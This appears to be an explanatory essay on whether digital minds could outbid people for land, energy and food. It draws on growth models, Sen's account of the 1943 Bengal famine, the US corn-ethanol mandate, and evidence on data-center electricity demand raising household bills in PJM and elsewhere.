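Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

where A is the level of technology, L is labor (human or AI), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. If labor and capital both grow by a factor of k while land and technology stay the same, wages are multiplied by k^(−c).

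How far wages fall depends on c, land's share of income. If c is 0.05 and labor and capital grow a hundredfold, wages fall by 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology would make up for that. If c is 0.3, wages fall by 75 percent, and technology would have to become four times as productive to make up for it. The rent on each hectare rises in both cases, by a factor of about 79 when c is 0.05 and about 25 when it is 0.3. Higher rents could therefore hurt a worker much more than lower wages would.

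Barnett thinks innovation could raise wages for many years but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, land and energy will still be scarce. His estimates of the chance of falling below subsistence apply only to wages. He is "broadly optimistic" about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government support or charity.

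### Comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. A venture capitalist who types faster than anyone else still hires a secretary, because typing would take time away from deals. Similarly, suppose some amount of computing power can produce either 1,000 dollars' worth of medical advice or 2,000 dollars' worth of engineering. A human doctor who produces only 200 dollars' worth of advice can still find work, because using AI for the appointment would mean giving up the more valuable engineering. The secretary and the doctor have a *comparative advantage*, meaning that they give up less by doing the job than the venture capitalist or the AI would.

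This protects people only if something limits AI without limiting them. Computing power is such a limit, since people don't need any. But AI and people both need energy, and Smith accepts that AI could bid up the price until people couldn't afford fuel or even food. Cars did something like this to horses. Horses could still pull carts, but the city land and human effort used to keep them became more valuable for other things.

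Smith doubts that energy will become the main limit. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy makes computing expensive. But people designed and built those factories. If digital minds learned to build them cheaply, energy could become the main cost. Smith also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he republished the essay in 2026, he added that laws might have to limit how much land and energy data centers can use.

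Barnett replies to such arguments that comparative advantage guarantees work but not a living wage. The doctor will have patients but might not earn enough from them to buy enough food. Smith concedes much the same point when he makes an exception for energy, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the supply of chips or energy will be harder to expand.

### Deserts, seas and space

Digital minds might not want farmland, because solar panels don't need rain or good soil. The Sahara covers about 900 million hectares and gets more sun than most wheat fields. If panels covered all of it and produced 1,000 megawatt-hours per hectare a year, they could supply about 30 times the electricity the world now uses. Data centers could stand next to the panels, so the power would not have to travel far.

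Empty land limits what anyone will bid for a wheat field. If generating power on free desert land costs a solar operator an extra 5 dollars per megawatt-hour, a field that would produce 1,000 megawatt-hours a year is worth at most 5,000 dollars a year to that operator. Bids of 500,000 dollars would be likely only if most of the suitable desert were already in use, or if governments kept digital minds out of it.

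How soon that could happen depends on growth. Electricity use would take about 115 years to grow 30-fold at 3 percent a year, but only 13 years at 30 percent. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, suggest that new technology may allow a lot of productive equipment to operate in international waters or in space. A squeeze on food would then come much later. It might still come because, as Barnett points out, even the solar system contains a limited amount of material that could support either farms or computers.

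People could also use less land per meal. Farmers already grow more on less land than they did in 2001, and some new foods need almost no fields. The Finnish company Solar Foods grows edible bacteria on hydrogen, which it makes with electricity. If a factory could turn electricity into food at 10 percent efficiency, one hectare of solar panels would feed about 94 people instead of 13. At a rent of 500,000 dollars per hectare, the land needed for one person's food would then cost about 5,300 dollars a year instead of 38,500. Many people in rich countries could afford that, but it is more than three times what a healthy diet costs there now.

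### The small share that goes to natural resources

Natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel. The share was much larger in the distant past and shows little sign of recovering. They expect it to reach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, but think it may stay low for a long time. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* likewise predicts that computers and robots, rather than land, will limit growth, but it bases this on a model that leaves out land and energy.

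Rents can rise sharply even if natural resources earn only a small share of total income. If the economy grew a hundredfold and resources still earned 5 percent of its income, their owners would receive a hundred times as much rent for the same land and minerals. People whose incomes also grew a hundredfold would notice no difference, but those whose incomes stayed the same could be priced out, at least if those bidding up rents wanted the kind of land that grows food.

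Housing shows that land can matter even when resources as a whole earn little. Rognlie (2016) concluded that a growing shortage of residential land helps explain why capital's share of income has risen. People got less housing, but rent per unit rose more than enough to offset this, so housing took a larger share of income.

### Song's spending condition

Cheap automated goods could push land rents up or down. Song models an economy in which people divide their resources between an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. The total rent on land is

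rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

where M is the economy's total resources, qX is what people spend on the automated good, and β/γ is how much they value land relative to everything else. Automation therefore raises land rents only if people end up spending less on automated goods in total.

Suppose M is 100 and people value land and everything else equally. They spend 40 on automated goods, so land rents are 60. Automation then halves the price of those goods. If people buy the same quantity, they spend 20 and land rents rise to 80. If they buy twice as much, rents stay at 60, and if they buy three times as much, rents fall to 40. Song shows that, when everyone is alike, the outcome depends on how quickly people tire of additional units of the good, with rents rising if they tire quickly.

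Digital minds might have almost unlimited uses for cheap computing, which in this model would lower land rents. But the model assumes that the automated good requires no land. Data centers and power stations need land, so almost unlimited demand for computing would probably raise bids for it. The result is also provisional, since the preprint has not been peer reviewed and Song relied heavily on generative AI to produce it.

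### Owning land

Higher rents make landowners richer, and at present most landowners are human. If people owned all the world's cropland, the rent they collectively received would equal the rent they paid through food prices. A person with an average share, about 0.19 hectares, would break even no matter how high rents rose. A household could own its land through a fund without farming it.

A family home is a weaker hedge. A large suburban lot of a tenth of a hectare would offset the higher land cost of wheat for only 1.3 people, and the family could not rent out the lot while living on it. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the value of a typical American house comes from the building or from being near other people. Land far from cities is so much cheaper that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres (160 hectares) of pasture in Montana.

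The hedge works only as long as people keep the land. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people might sell because they may be less patient than AIs, and because AIs may be able to earn more from the same land. If a field brings in 5,000 dollars a year, a person who discounts future income at 5 percent a year would value it at 100,000 dollars, while a digital mind that discounts at 2 percent would value it at 250,000. Both would be happy with any price in between. The seller is no worse off at the time, but if they spend the money on living expenses, they have nothing left to protect them when rents rise.

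To protect people from rising land and energy prices, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest forbidding them to sell their land to AIs and giving them permanent rights to a supply of energy. They also consider an income that rises with the prices of land and energy. A government could fund this income by taxing land rents, since the tax would not reduce the amount of land. Trammell and Patel object that resource taxes can't raise more than about 5 percent of total income, too little to keep inequality down. Paying for food would take much less, and revenue from a tax on farmland would rise along with the rents that made food expensive. Getting an electorate made up mostly of digital minds to vote for the tax would be harder than raising enough money from it.

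### Owning growing assets

People could also keep up by owning part of the growing economy. According to *Superintelligence 17*, another online discussion of Bostrom's book, he expects that capital would earn all the income and that humans who own it would become very wealthy. Trammell and Patel think interest rates in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than 5 percent.

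Suppose the economy and the price of food both grow by 20 percent a year, and shares return 25 percent. Someone who now spends 1,530 dollars a year on food could pay for it forever with about 31,000 dollars in shares. The same person with 500,000 dollars in a bank account earning 2 percent after general inflation would run out of money in about 25 years.

The shareholder's advantage shrinks if other owners save nearly all their income. In an economy that runs entirely on capital, growth is roughly the rate of return multiplied by the share of income that owners reinvest. Reinvesting 80 percent of a 25 percent return gives the 20 percent growth in this example. If digital minds reinvested 99 percent, growth would be 24.75 percent. If food prices rose just as fast, the shareholder would need about 612,000 dollars.

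### Who loses

People who own neither land nor assets that grow with the economy are in the most danger. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no shares in 2022. Even people who own shares may miss much of the growth, because private companies hold a rising fraction of corporate capital and usually sell stakes only to large investors.

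Higher land prices would raise a tenant's rent and grocery bills, while any money the tenant had in the bank would barely grow. Living in a country rich in land or minerals would not necessarily help, because foreigners may own them. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate by the economist Thomas Piketty that about half of South Africa's natural resources are foreign-owned.

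## Being outbid for food: the Bengal famine and the biofuel boom

People who own neither land nor assets that grow in value live on what they can sell, usually their labor. The economist Amartya Sen built a theory of famine on this fact in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He defines a person's *exchange entitlement* as all the combinations of goods the person can get, by trade or production, in exchange for what they own, including their labor. A person starves when none of those combinations includes enough food, even if the shops are full.

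For someone who sells only one thing, the most food they can get is

food = quantity sold × price of what they sell / price of food

People can afford less food when they sell less, when the price of what they sell drops, or when food becomes more expensive. A bad harvest raises food prices, but Sen points out that they can also rise when other people get richer and buy more.

### A wage measured in rice

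Suppose a farm laborer earns 10 dollars a day, rice costs 1 dollar a kilogram, and the family eats 4 kilograms a day. Rice takes 40 percent of the wage. If the price triples and the wage stays the same, the family's daily rice costs 12 dollars. The whole wage buys only 3.3 kilograms, leaving nothing for fuel or medicine.

A sharecropper, who farms someone else's land for part of the crop, might have been just as poor. But if the sharecropper's share is 10 kilograms a day, the family still eats 4 and can sell the other 6 kilograms for $18 instead of $6. A barber is worse off than the laborer, because hungry customers stop paying for haircuts.

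The laborer's family is 2 dollars short each day, so savings of 100 dollars would last 50 days. If wages caught up within that time, the family would survive but be poorer.

### Bengal in 1943

Bengal was a province of British India and is now divided between India and Bangladesh. In 1942 Japan conquered Burma, which had supplied some of Bengal's rice, and in October a cyclone and then a fungus damaged the main rice crop. The famine that followed killed about 1.5 million people according to the official inquiry, and about 3 million according to Sen, who used the inquiry's method. Many died of cholera, malaria and smallpox after the worst of the hunger had passed.

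The inquiry blamed a serious shortage of rice. Sen used its production figures, added wheat, and calculated that Bengal had 11 percent more grain in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. Grain per person was still nearly 7 percent higher after allowing for population growth and for imports that arrived late in the year. The rice supply was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years.

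Prices changed far more than that. Rice sold wholesale in Calcutta for 13 to 14 rupees per maund in December 1942 and for 37 rupees the following August. In Birbhum district, unskilled farm wages in May 1943 were 35 percent higher than in December 1941, but rice cost more than five times as much. A day's work therefore bought about a quarter as much rice as before. By summer, what a barber earned from a haircut bought less than a fifth as much.

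Sen calls the Bengal famine a "boom famine." The government was paying for military construction and supplies largely by printing money, and people with war-related jobs could afford more food. Most farm laborers did not share in the boom. Official policy protected Calcutta, where much of the war production took place. Schemes run by employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million workers there and their families. In March 1943 the government went back to buying rice in the countryside at the market price, however high, which drove rural prices up sharply. Other provinces had banned grain exports, so cheaper rice from outside could not bring prices down.

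The best survey of the victims, by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and colleagues, covered a fifth of the families in 386 villages. It recorded how many became destitute but not how many died.

| Main occupation | Families that became destitute, January 1943 to May 1944 |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% |
| Transport (small sample) | 6.0% |
| Farm labor | 4.6% |
| Crafts | 3.8% |
| Trade | 2.2% |
| Peasant farming and sharecropping | 1.3% |

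Fishermen also suffered because the army had removed boats that an invading Japanese force might use. A separate survey of five villages in Faridpur, which comes closer to measuring deaths, found that 40 percent of farm laborers' families were "wiped off" during 1943, compared with 6 percent of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. This is roughly the order the theory predicts, since people who grew rice did much better than people who had to buy it.

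### The dispute over the harvest

Sen's claim that Bengal had enough food depends on official crop estimates, which local officials made largely by judging how far each harvest departed from normal. Bowbrick (2026), in *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi's Paper*, restates his 1986 argument that the harvest was much worse than Sen believed. He quotes Mahalanobis, who noted that the official estimate for the 1940–41 crop was nearly 27 percent below the ten-year average, "and yet nothing untoward had happened." If that crop was really much larger than the estimate, 1941 was not a lean year, and a 1943 figure above the official 1941 figure does not show that Bengal had enough rice in 1943.

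The historian Mark Tauger made a related argument in *Entitlement, Shortage and the 1943 Bengal Famine*, using records from two rice research stations where the yields of many varieties had collapsed in 1942. Unlike the official estimates, these records were measurements of crops, but two stations can't show what happened across a province.

Bengal might also have started 1943 with less rice left over from earlier years, but nobody measured these stocks. Sen averaged supply over two and three years to look for a gradual decline and found none, but his averages rely on the same doubtful crop estimates.

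Bowbrick also argues that the war boom could not have raised food consumption enough to explain the price of rice in 1943. If a tenth of the population had gone from eating 14 ounces of grain a day to 17, total demand would have risen by only 1.8 percent. Even if people barely cut back when prices rose, with an elasticity of 0.1, this would have raised the price by only about 20 percent. At the same elasticity, losing one-ninth of the supply would have more than tripled it. The price therefore rose as far as it did because either the harvest was short or someone was keeping rice off the market.

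Sen thought that farmers and traders were holding back rice, partly from panic and partly to sell it later at a higher price. Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, found little sign of large hoards. In June 1943 the provincial government sent 30,000 temporary workers to search the countryside for hidden rice, and in August 2,850 officers searched Calcutta and neighboring Howrah for two days. The searchers found mostly ordinary household and business stocks. If traders had been holding large hoards, prices should have collapsed when they released them after the next harvest, but the price of rice in early 1944, adjusted for inflation, was about the same as two years earlier.

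Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortage, though nobody can now measure it. One leading merchant put it at a million tons, or about a ninth of a normal year's output. Ó Gráda thinks Bengal could have coped with this in peacetime, and he blames the famine mainly on the British war cabinet, which refused to spare enough ships to bring in grain.

Bowbrick and Sen have accused each other of misrepresenting their sources. The critics have the better case on the size of the harvest, because Sen's figures are too weak to show that there was enough food.

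But a shortage alone doesn't explain who starved. In Ó Gráda's account, the harvest fell most in western Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths up to mid-1944 were in the east. The eastern districts normally had to bring in rice, and by late 1943 its black-market price in parts of the east was about twice that in Calcutta. On either view, most of those who died were people whose earnings no longer bought enough rice, while people with protected supplies or higher incomes went on eating. The two sides also agree on the remedy, since Sen accepts that Bengal needed large food imports whatever had caused the famine.

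### Corn for cars

A more recent case involved crops used to fuel machines. The United States first required fuel companies to use a minimum amount of renewable fuel in 2005, and greatly expanded the requirement in 2007. Nearly all of this fuel was ethanol made from corn. By about 2010, ethanol plants used around 40 percent of the American corn crop, up from about 14 percent in 2005. Filling a 15-gallon tank with pure ethanol takes about 136 kilograms of corn, which contains as many calories as a person eats in six months.

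Once there are plants that turn corn into ethanol, the price of fuel affects the price of food. A bushel of corn (about 25 kilograms) makes roughly 2.8 gallons of ethanol. Suppose ethanol sells for 2 dollars a gallon and production costs other than corn are 60 cents a gallon. The plant can then pay up to 3.92 dollars for a bushel. If ethanol rises to 3 dollars, it can pay up to 6.72 dollars. Even if people eat no more corn than before, a 50 percent rise in the price of ethanol increases the most a plant can pay for corn by 71 percent.

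Roberts and Schlenker (2013), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, estimated how much the American biofuel mandate raised food prices. They converted the world's corn, wheat, rice and soybeans into calories and treated them as one market. These four crops provide about three-quarters of the calories people get from crops, directly or through animal feed. The 2009 mandate used about 5 percent of the four crops' calories.

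To predict the effect on prices, Roberts and Schlenker needed to know how strongly farmers and consumers respond to price. They used changes in the weather to measure this, because prices and harvests affect each other and simply comparing the two can't show it. Bad weather this year raises prices without making people want less food, so it shows how far buyers cut back. Bad weather last year leaves less grain in storage and raises the price farmers expect for their next crop, so it shows how much more they grow. They estimated elasticities of roughly 0.05 for demand and 0.1 for supply.

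The price has to rise until lower consumption and extra production together replace the diverted crops:

price rise ≈ share of crops diverted / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

With these rounded figures, the price rise is 5 / 0.15, or about 33 percent. Roberts and Schlenker estimated about 30 percent. But making ethanol uses only the starch in corn, and farmers feed the rest to cattle and other animals. If a third of the calories return to the food supply this way, the estimated price rise falls to about 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 14 to 35 percent.

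Later estimates are mostly similar. *Commodity Storage and the Market Effects of Biofuel Policies* (Carter, Rausser and Smith, 2017) found that the expanded mandate raised corn prices by about 30 percent. *Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark and colleagues, 2022) found the same increase for corn and a 20 percent increase for other crops. *Impacts of Ethanol Policy on Corn Prices* (Condon, Klemick and Wolverton, 2015), a review of studies published between 2007 and 2014, found that each extra billion gallons of ethanol raised corn prices by 2 to 3 percent on average.

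Some economists think the law mattered less, because expensive oil and state bans on a competing fuel additive would have increased ethanol production anyway. People buying food are affected the same way whether fuel companies bid for corn because of a law or because it is profitable.

### Poor consumers in 2007 and 2008

World food prices rose steeply in 2007 and the first half of 2008. Ethanol was only one cause, along with expensive oil, bad harvests and low stocks. Rice, which is hardly used for ethanol, rose the most. Its export price more than doubled in about six months, largely because India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted sales and importers rushed to buy.

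A 20 percent rise in staple prices costs a household 12 percent of its budget if it spends 60 percent of that budget on staples, and less than 1 percent if it spends 3 percent. In January 2007, tens of thousands of people marched in Mexico City over the price of tortillas. In April 2008, riots over food prices in Haiti, which imported most of its rice, led the senate to dismiss the prime minister.

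*Implications of Higher Global Food Prices for Poverty in Low-Income Countries* (Ivanic and Martin, 2008) used household surveys to simulate the immediate effect of the price rises, and estimated that they had pushed about 105 million people into poverty. The FAO announced at the time that the number of hungry people had jumped, but its revised figures in 2012 no longer showed a large spike. Incomes were growing quickly in China and India, and many governments shielded their own consumers.

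Many poor people also grow food or work for farmers. In *Food Prices and Poverty* (2018), Derek Headey found that over periods of a few years, higher food prices were associated with falling poverty, probably because farm incomes and rural wages rose. If digital minds ran the farms, poor people would lose this offset because the extra income would no longer go to human farmers and laborers.

### Speed, assets and relief

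A richer group can ruin a poorer one just by buying what it wants. American drivers didn't want to make anyone hungry, and neither did most of the people in Calcutta who bought rice with wages from war work. The ethanol boom did much less harm than the price rises in Bengal, partly because it developed over several years, which gave farmers time to plant more and wages time to rise. In Bengal, the price of rice nearly tripled in eight months, before the next main harvest.

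Owning property helped people in Bengal less than they might have expected. Ó Gráda reports 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, and almost 23 percent of families had to sell or mortgage some or all of their rice land. In Diamond Harbour, near Calcutta, land sold for about 184 rupees, within the 150 to 200 typical in 1939. Rice had become several times more expensive, so the same field bought far less food. Savings can therefore lose buying power when people need them most, if many hungry people have to sell at once and few can afford to buy. In an economy full of rich digital buyers, land and shares would probably hold their value better, so sellers would at least get more food for them.

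Relief could have saved many people in Bengal even after prices rose. The government never formally declared a famine. A declaration would have obliged it to provide work and rations, and Sen quotes the governor's explanation that "we simply have not the food to give the prescribed ration." In the summer of 1943 the war cabinet in London, which Bengal's voters had no say in choosing, offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, to wait in Ceylon for instructions.

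## Data-center electricity demand and household power bills since 2023

Households and data centers buy electricity from the same grids, so a data-center boom can raise costs for households, as wartime spending in Calcutta raised them for villagers who bought rice. Data centers, which house the computers behind AI and other online services, used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023. ConsumerAffairs' *How much are data centers affecting your electric bill?* reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects that share to reach 11.8 percent by 2030. Virginia has more data centers than any other state. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electric utility, estimates that they bought 28 percent of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year, according to Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*.

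People own these data centers, and public officials approve much of what households pay for power. The case can therefore show how a rich new buyer affects everyone else's prices and how costs move from one group of customers to another, but not how digital minds would behave as sellers.

### Three routes to a household bill

New demand can raise a household's bill through three kinds of cost. *Capacity charges* pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. *Wholesale energy prices* are what utilities pay for the electricity itself. *Shared network costs*, which utilities spread over all their customers, cover transmission lines, substations and local wires. Some regions lack one of these; Texas, for example, holds no capacity auction.

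A rise in wholesale power prices raises household bills by a smaller percentage, because bills also pay for wires, meters and staff. If wholesale power makes up half the retail price and the utility passes on the whole increase, a 6 percent rise in the wholesale price adds 3 percent to the bill, or 4.50 dollars to a monthly bill of 150 dollars. Utilities that own their power plants or buy electricity years ahead pass on less of the increase, or pass it on later.

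Sellers quote capacity prices in dollars per megawatt per day, so the effect on a bill depends on how much power a household needs at the peak. A household that needs 2 kilowatts would pay about 21 dollars a year at a price of 28.92 dollars, and about 237 dollars a year at a price of 325 dollars.

### PJM's capacity auctions

Those two prices come from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year starting in June, adds a reserve, and buys enough capacity to cover the total. It accepts the cheapest offers from plant owners first. Every accepted seller receives roughly the price of the most expensive offer PJM needs, so a small shortage can raise the price of all the capacity.

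The table combines figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) with estimates by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. Hammer lists those estimates auction by auction in *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States*.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Price in most of PJM without the cap (simulated) | Total charges | Part due to data centers |
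|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | no cap | $10.9 billion | no estimate |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no cap | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | no cap | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The 2028/29 price is about double the 2018/19 price and eleven times the 2024/25 price, which was unusually low. Since 2025/26, PJM has also rated plants differently, counting less of what each one can produce, so prices before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

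The monitor's estimates compare each auction's charges with what they would have been without data-center demand, including demand that PJM only forecasts. Utility Dive reports that the difference over four auctions totals 29.4 billion dollars, or 46 percent of all charges. Subtracting the estimated difference from each auction's total leaves about 5.4 billion dollars for 2025/26 and 10.1 billion for 2028/29, so capacity charges would have nearly doubled even without data centers. Hammer notes that PJM lost more than 9 gigawatts of capacity to plant retirements between 2023 and 2025.

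Households will pay only part of the 29.4 billion dollars, because data centers and other businesses pay capacity charges too. PJM also warns that the auction totals overstate what customers pay, because some utilities own plants or have bought capacity separately. The monitor that made the estimate also has a view on policy, as it wants PJM to leave forecast data centers out of the auction and make them supply their own power plants.

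Prices based on forecasts can rise before a data center uses any electricity. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) points out that a region that pays plants only for the electricity they deliver would avoid this particular shock. In November 2026, state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, 2026).

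Bills rose when the 2025/26 price took effect in June 2025. A typical customer of PSE&G, a New Jersey utility, began paying $26.87 more a month. The state's utility board, quoted by Hammer, called the auction "the main driver" but did not say how much of the increase came from data centers. The effect was smaller elsewhere. PJM estimated that higher capacity costs could add 1.5 to 5 percent to some household bills, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*.

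### What the price cap did

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, negotiated a price cap with PJM after the 2025/26 auction. The cap came with a price floor, and the American Public Power Association says PJM set both for four auctions in coordination with the governors of all 13 states. The price has hit the cap in all three auctions held under it so far.

In the 2028/29 auction, the cap lowered total charges from a simulated 29.7 billion dollars to 16.4 billion. In PJM's simulation, a price 71 percent higher would have bought only 77 more megawatts, an increase of less than 0.1 percent. Almost all of the extra 13.3 billion dollars would have gone to plants that were willing to sell for less.

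The simulation uses sellers' actual offers, so it can't show how many plants investors would have built if they had expected years of higher prices. PJM thinks the cap can discourage investment. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives two other reasons investors hesitate: nobody knows how fast data centers will grow, and PJM may soon change its market rules.

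PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than it needed for 2028/29, a shortfall of about 4 percent. The grid will have smaller reserves, though blackouts will not necessarily follow. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 525 megawatts.

Customers may later pay some of what the cap saved them. Phillips, in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, describes PJM's plan to buy the missing 6,831 megawatts separately, through 15-year contracts at up to 555 dollars per megawatt-day, almost exactly the price the auction would have reached without the cap. Federal regulators accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it until the end of February 2027. In October PJM proposed dividing the cost according to the growth of large users, which would shift more of it to areas where data centers are expanding.

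PJM also tested the auction for market power by checking whether there would be enough capacity without a seller and its two largest rivals. The region as a whole failed, so PJM limited the prices that owners of existing plants could ask. The auction price still reached the cap, so scarcity can raise prices a lot even when regulators keep individual sellers from inflating them.

### Wholesale energy prices

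A megawatt-hour of wholesale power in PJM cost 114.50 dollars in total during the first six months of 2026, which was 50 percent more than the 76.16 dollars it had cost a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) breaks down the increase.

| Part of the wholesale cost | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
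| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.23 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
| Everything, including small items | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

Data centers added 11.11 dollars per megawatt-hour to wholesale costs in the first half of 2026 by making capacity more expensive. This was at most 29 percent of the increase in wholesale costs. If utilities passed all of it on, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about 11 dollars more each month. Data centers probably raised the price of energy as well, but the monitor did not estimate by how much.

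Fuel and similar running costs accounted for 35 percent of the rise in the hourly market price of energy. Another 45 percent came from penalties that PJM's pricing system applies when flows exceed a transmission line's limit. Data centers can cause such congestion, as can storms and broken equipment. Market power accounted for about 9 percent. In 2025 as a whole, according to Monitoring Analytics, fuel and similar costs made up 58.5 percent of the rise.

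In a study published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026, Cornell University researchers estimated that data centers had raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by almost 20 percent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and about 17 percent around Dallas and Fort Worth, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*. Kantra, in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, gives a figure of 15 percent for Virginia. The researchers found no significant change in New York, which has fewer data centers. Where wholesale power makes up half the retail price, a 15 percent rise in wholesale prices would raise a bill by up to 7.5 percent.

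A University of Southern California study found a smaller, more local effect. When a place on the grid got its first data center, congestion there added $2.30 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale price in the first year, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics. That is about $2.30 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours in that time.

In Texas, developers have announced far more data centers than the state has today. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled 371 of these projects, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their representative case, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges caused the rest, so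 making data centers pay for every new transmission line would leave most of the increase in place. The increase fell to 0.92 cents when new gas plants were allowed near the data centers, and rose to 1.87 cents when data centers paid no share of transmission.

### Who pays for the grid

The Cornell researchers also compared what each group of customers paid with the costs that group caused. They combined records of demand and construction on four large American grids from 2020 to 2025 with data on about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers. Infrastructure spending on those grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025.

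| Customers | Costs caused in 2025 | Costs paid in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | $8.25 billion | $3.12 billion |
| Households | just under $3.5 billion | more than $16 billion |

Data centers paid 38 percent of the costs they caused. The researchers say this is mainly because grid operators often split the cost of new lines according to past consumption. A data center that has not opened yet has none, so existing customers pay for the lines it will use.

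These figures also suggest that data centers were not the main reason households overpaid. Households paid at least 12.5 billion dollars more than the costs they caused, while data centers paid 5.1 billion less than theirs. Even if households covered that whole shortfall, it would explain only about two-fifths of what they overpaid. If all the figures cover the same spending, other businesses must also have paid less than their share. The result depends on how the researchers decided who caused each cost, which is hard to settle for a power line that serves many customers.

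The study found that rural and poorer households bore more of the burden. According to Kantra, the share of rural households spending over 6 percent of their income on energy rose 76 percent more than the urban share. CBS News instead reports that some rural and poorer areas had cost increases 76 percent larger than those in cities. Kantra's more specific figure does not mean that rural bills rose by 76 percent. West Virginia and Ohio had some of the largest price increases linked to data centers and some of the lowest reported use of generative AI.

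Customers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania also help pay for grid upgrades tied to data centers in Virginia. In May 2026, Maryland's public advocate for electricity customers complained to federal regulators that PJM's rules assigned Marylanders $2 billion in costs for transmission built for data centers, mostly to serve growth in other states. The advocate expects this to add about $1.6 billion to their bills over ten years, according to Phillips. Another report, discussed in EnergySage's *This scientist added up what AI is costing you*, found that consumers in seven states were paying $4.3 billion to connect data centers to the grid.

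### When new demand lowers bills

A large new customer can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of 1 billion dollars a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so fixed costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year and fixed costs stay the same, they fall to about 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

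| What the utility spends and sells | Fixed costs per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| No data center | 10.0 cents |
| Data center uses spare capacity | 8.3 cents |
| New plants and lines cost $200 million a year | 10.0 cents |
| New plants and lines cost $400 million a year | 11.7 cents |
| They cost $200 million, but the data center buys only a quarter of what it planned | 11.4 cents |

Several studies suggest that, until recently, the savings were often larger than the costs. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities largely fund, studied American electricity prices from 2015 to 2024. It found that average retail prices fell by 3.5 percent each time data-center capacity doubled, according to Fortune (2026). EPRI (2026) also found no sign that costs had shifted onto households. Asa Watten, one of the researchers, warned that prices could rise if utilities built for data centers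 that never arrived.

EPRI's data end just before the year covered by the Cornell researchers' main results, and just before PJM's high capacity prices took effect, so both studies may be right. A grid can add customers at low cost until its spare capacity runs out. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a sponsored white paper, notes that some of the largest rate increases came where demand had fallen. It adds that Lawrence Berkeley researchers found similar results except in the PJM region, where supply is now tightest.

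Long Lam and Natalie Northrup of the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, modeled how adding one huge customer to the grid would affect other customers' rates under dozens of conditions. Those rates fell by about 6 percent in the best case and rose by about 9 percent in the worst, they said in Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. The result depended mostly on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the new customer used as much power as promised, and how much it had to pay under the rules.

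The average effect on actual prices also appears modest so far. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities serving them. They estimate that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised household electricity prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour (0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour), according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. That is about 4 percent of the increase households experienced. They found a clear increase only from data centers that rent space to other firms, not from those belonging to the largest technology companies. The paper is preliminary, and its average could hide much larger effects in places short of power.

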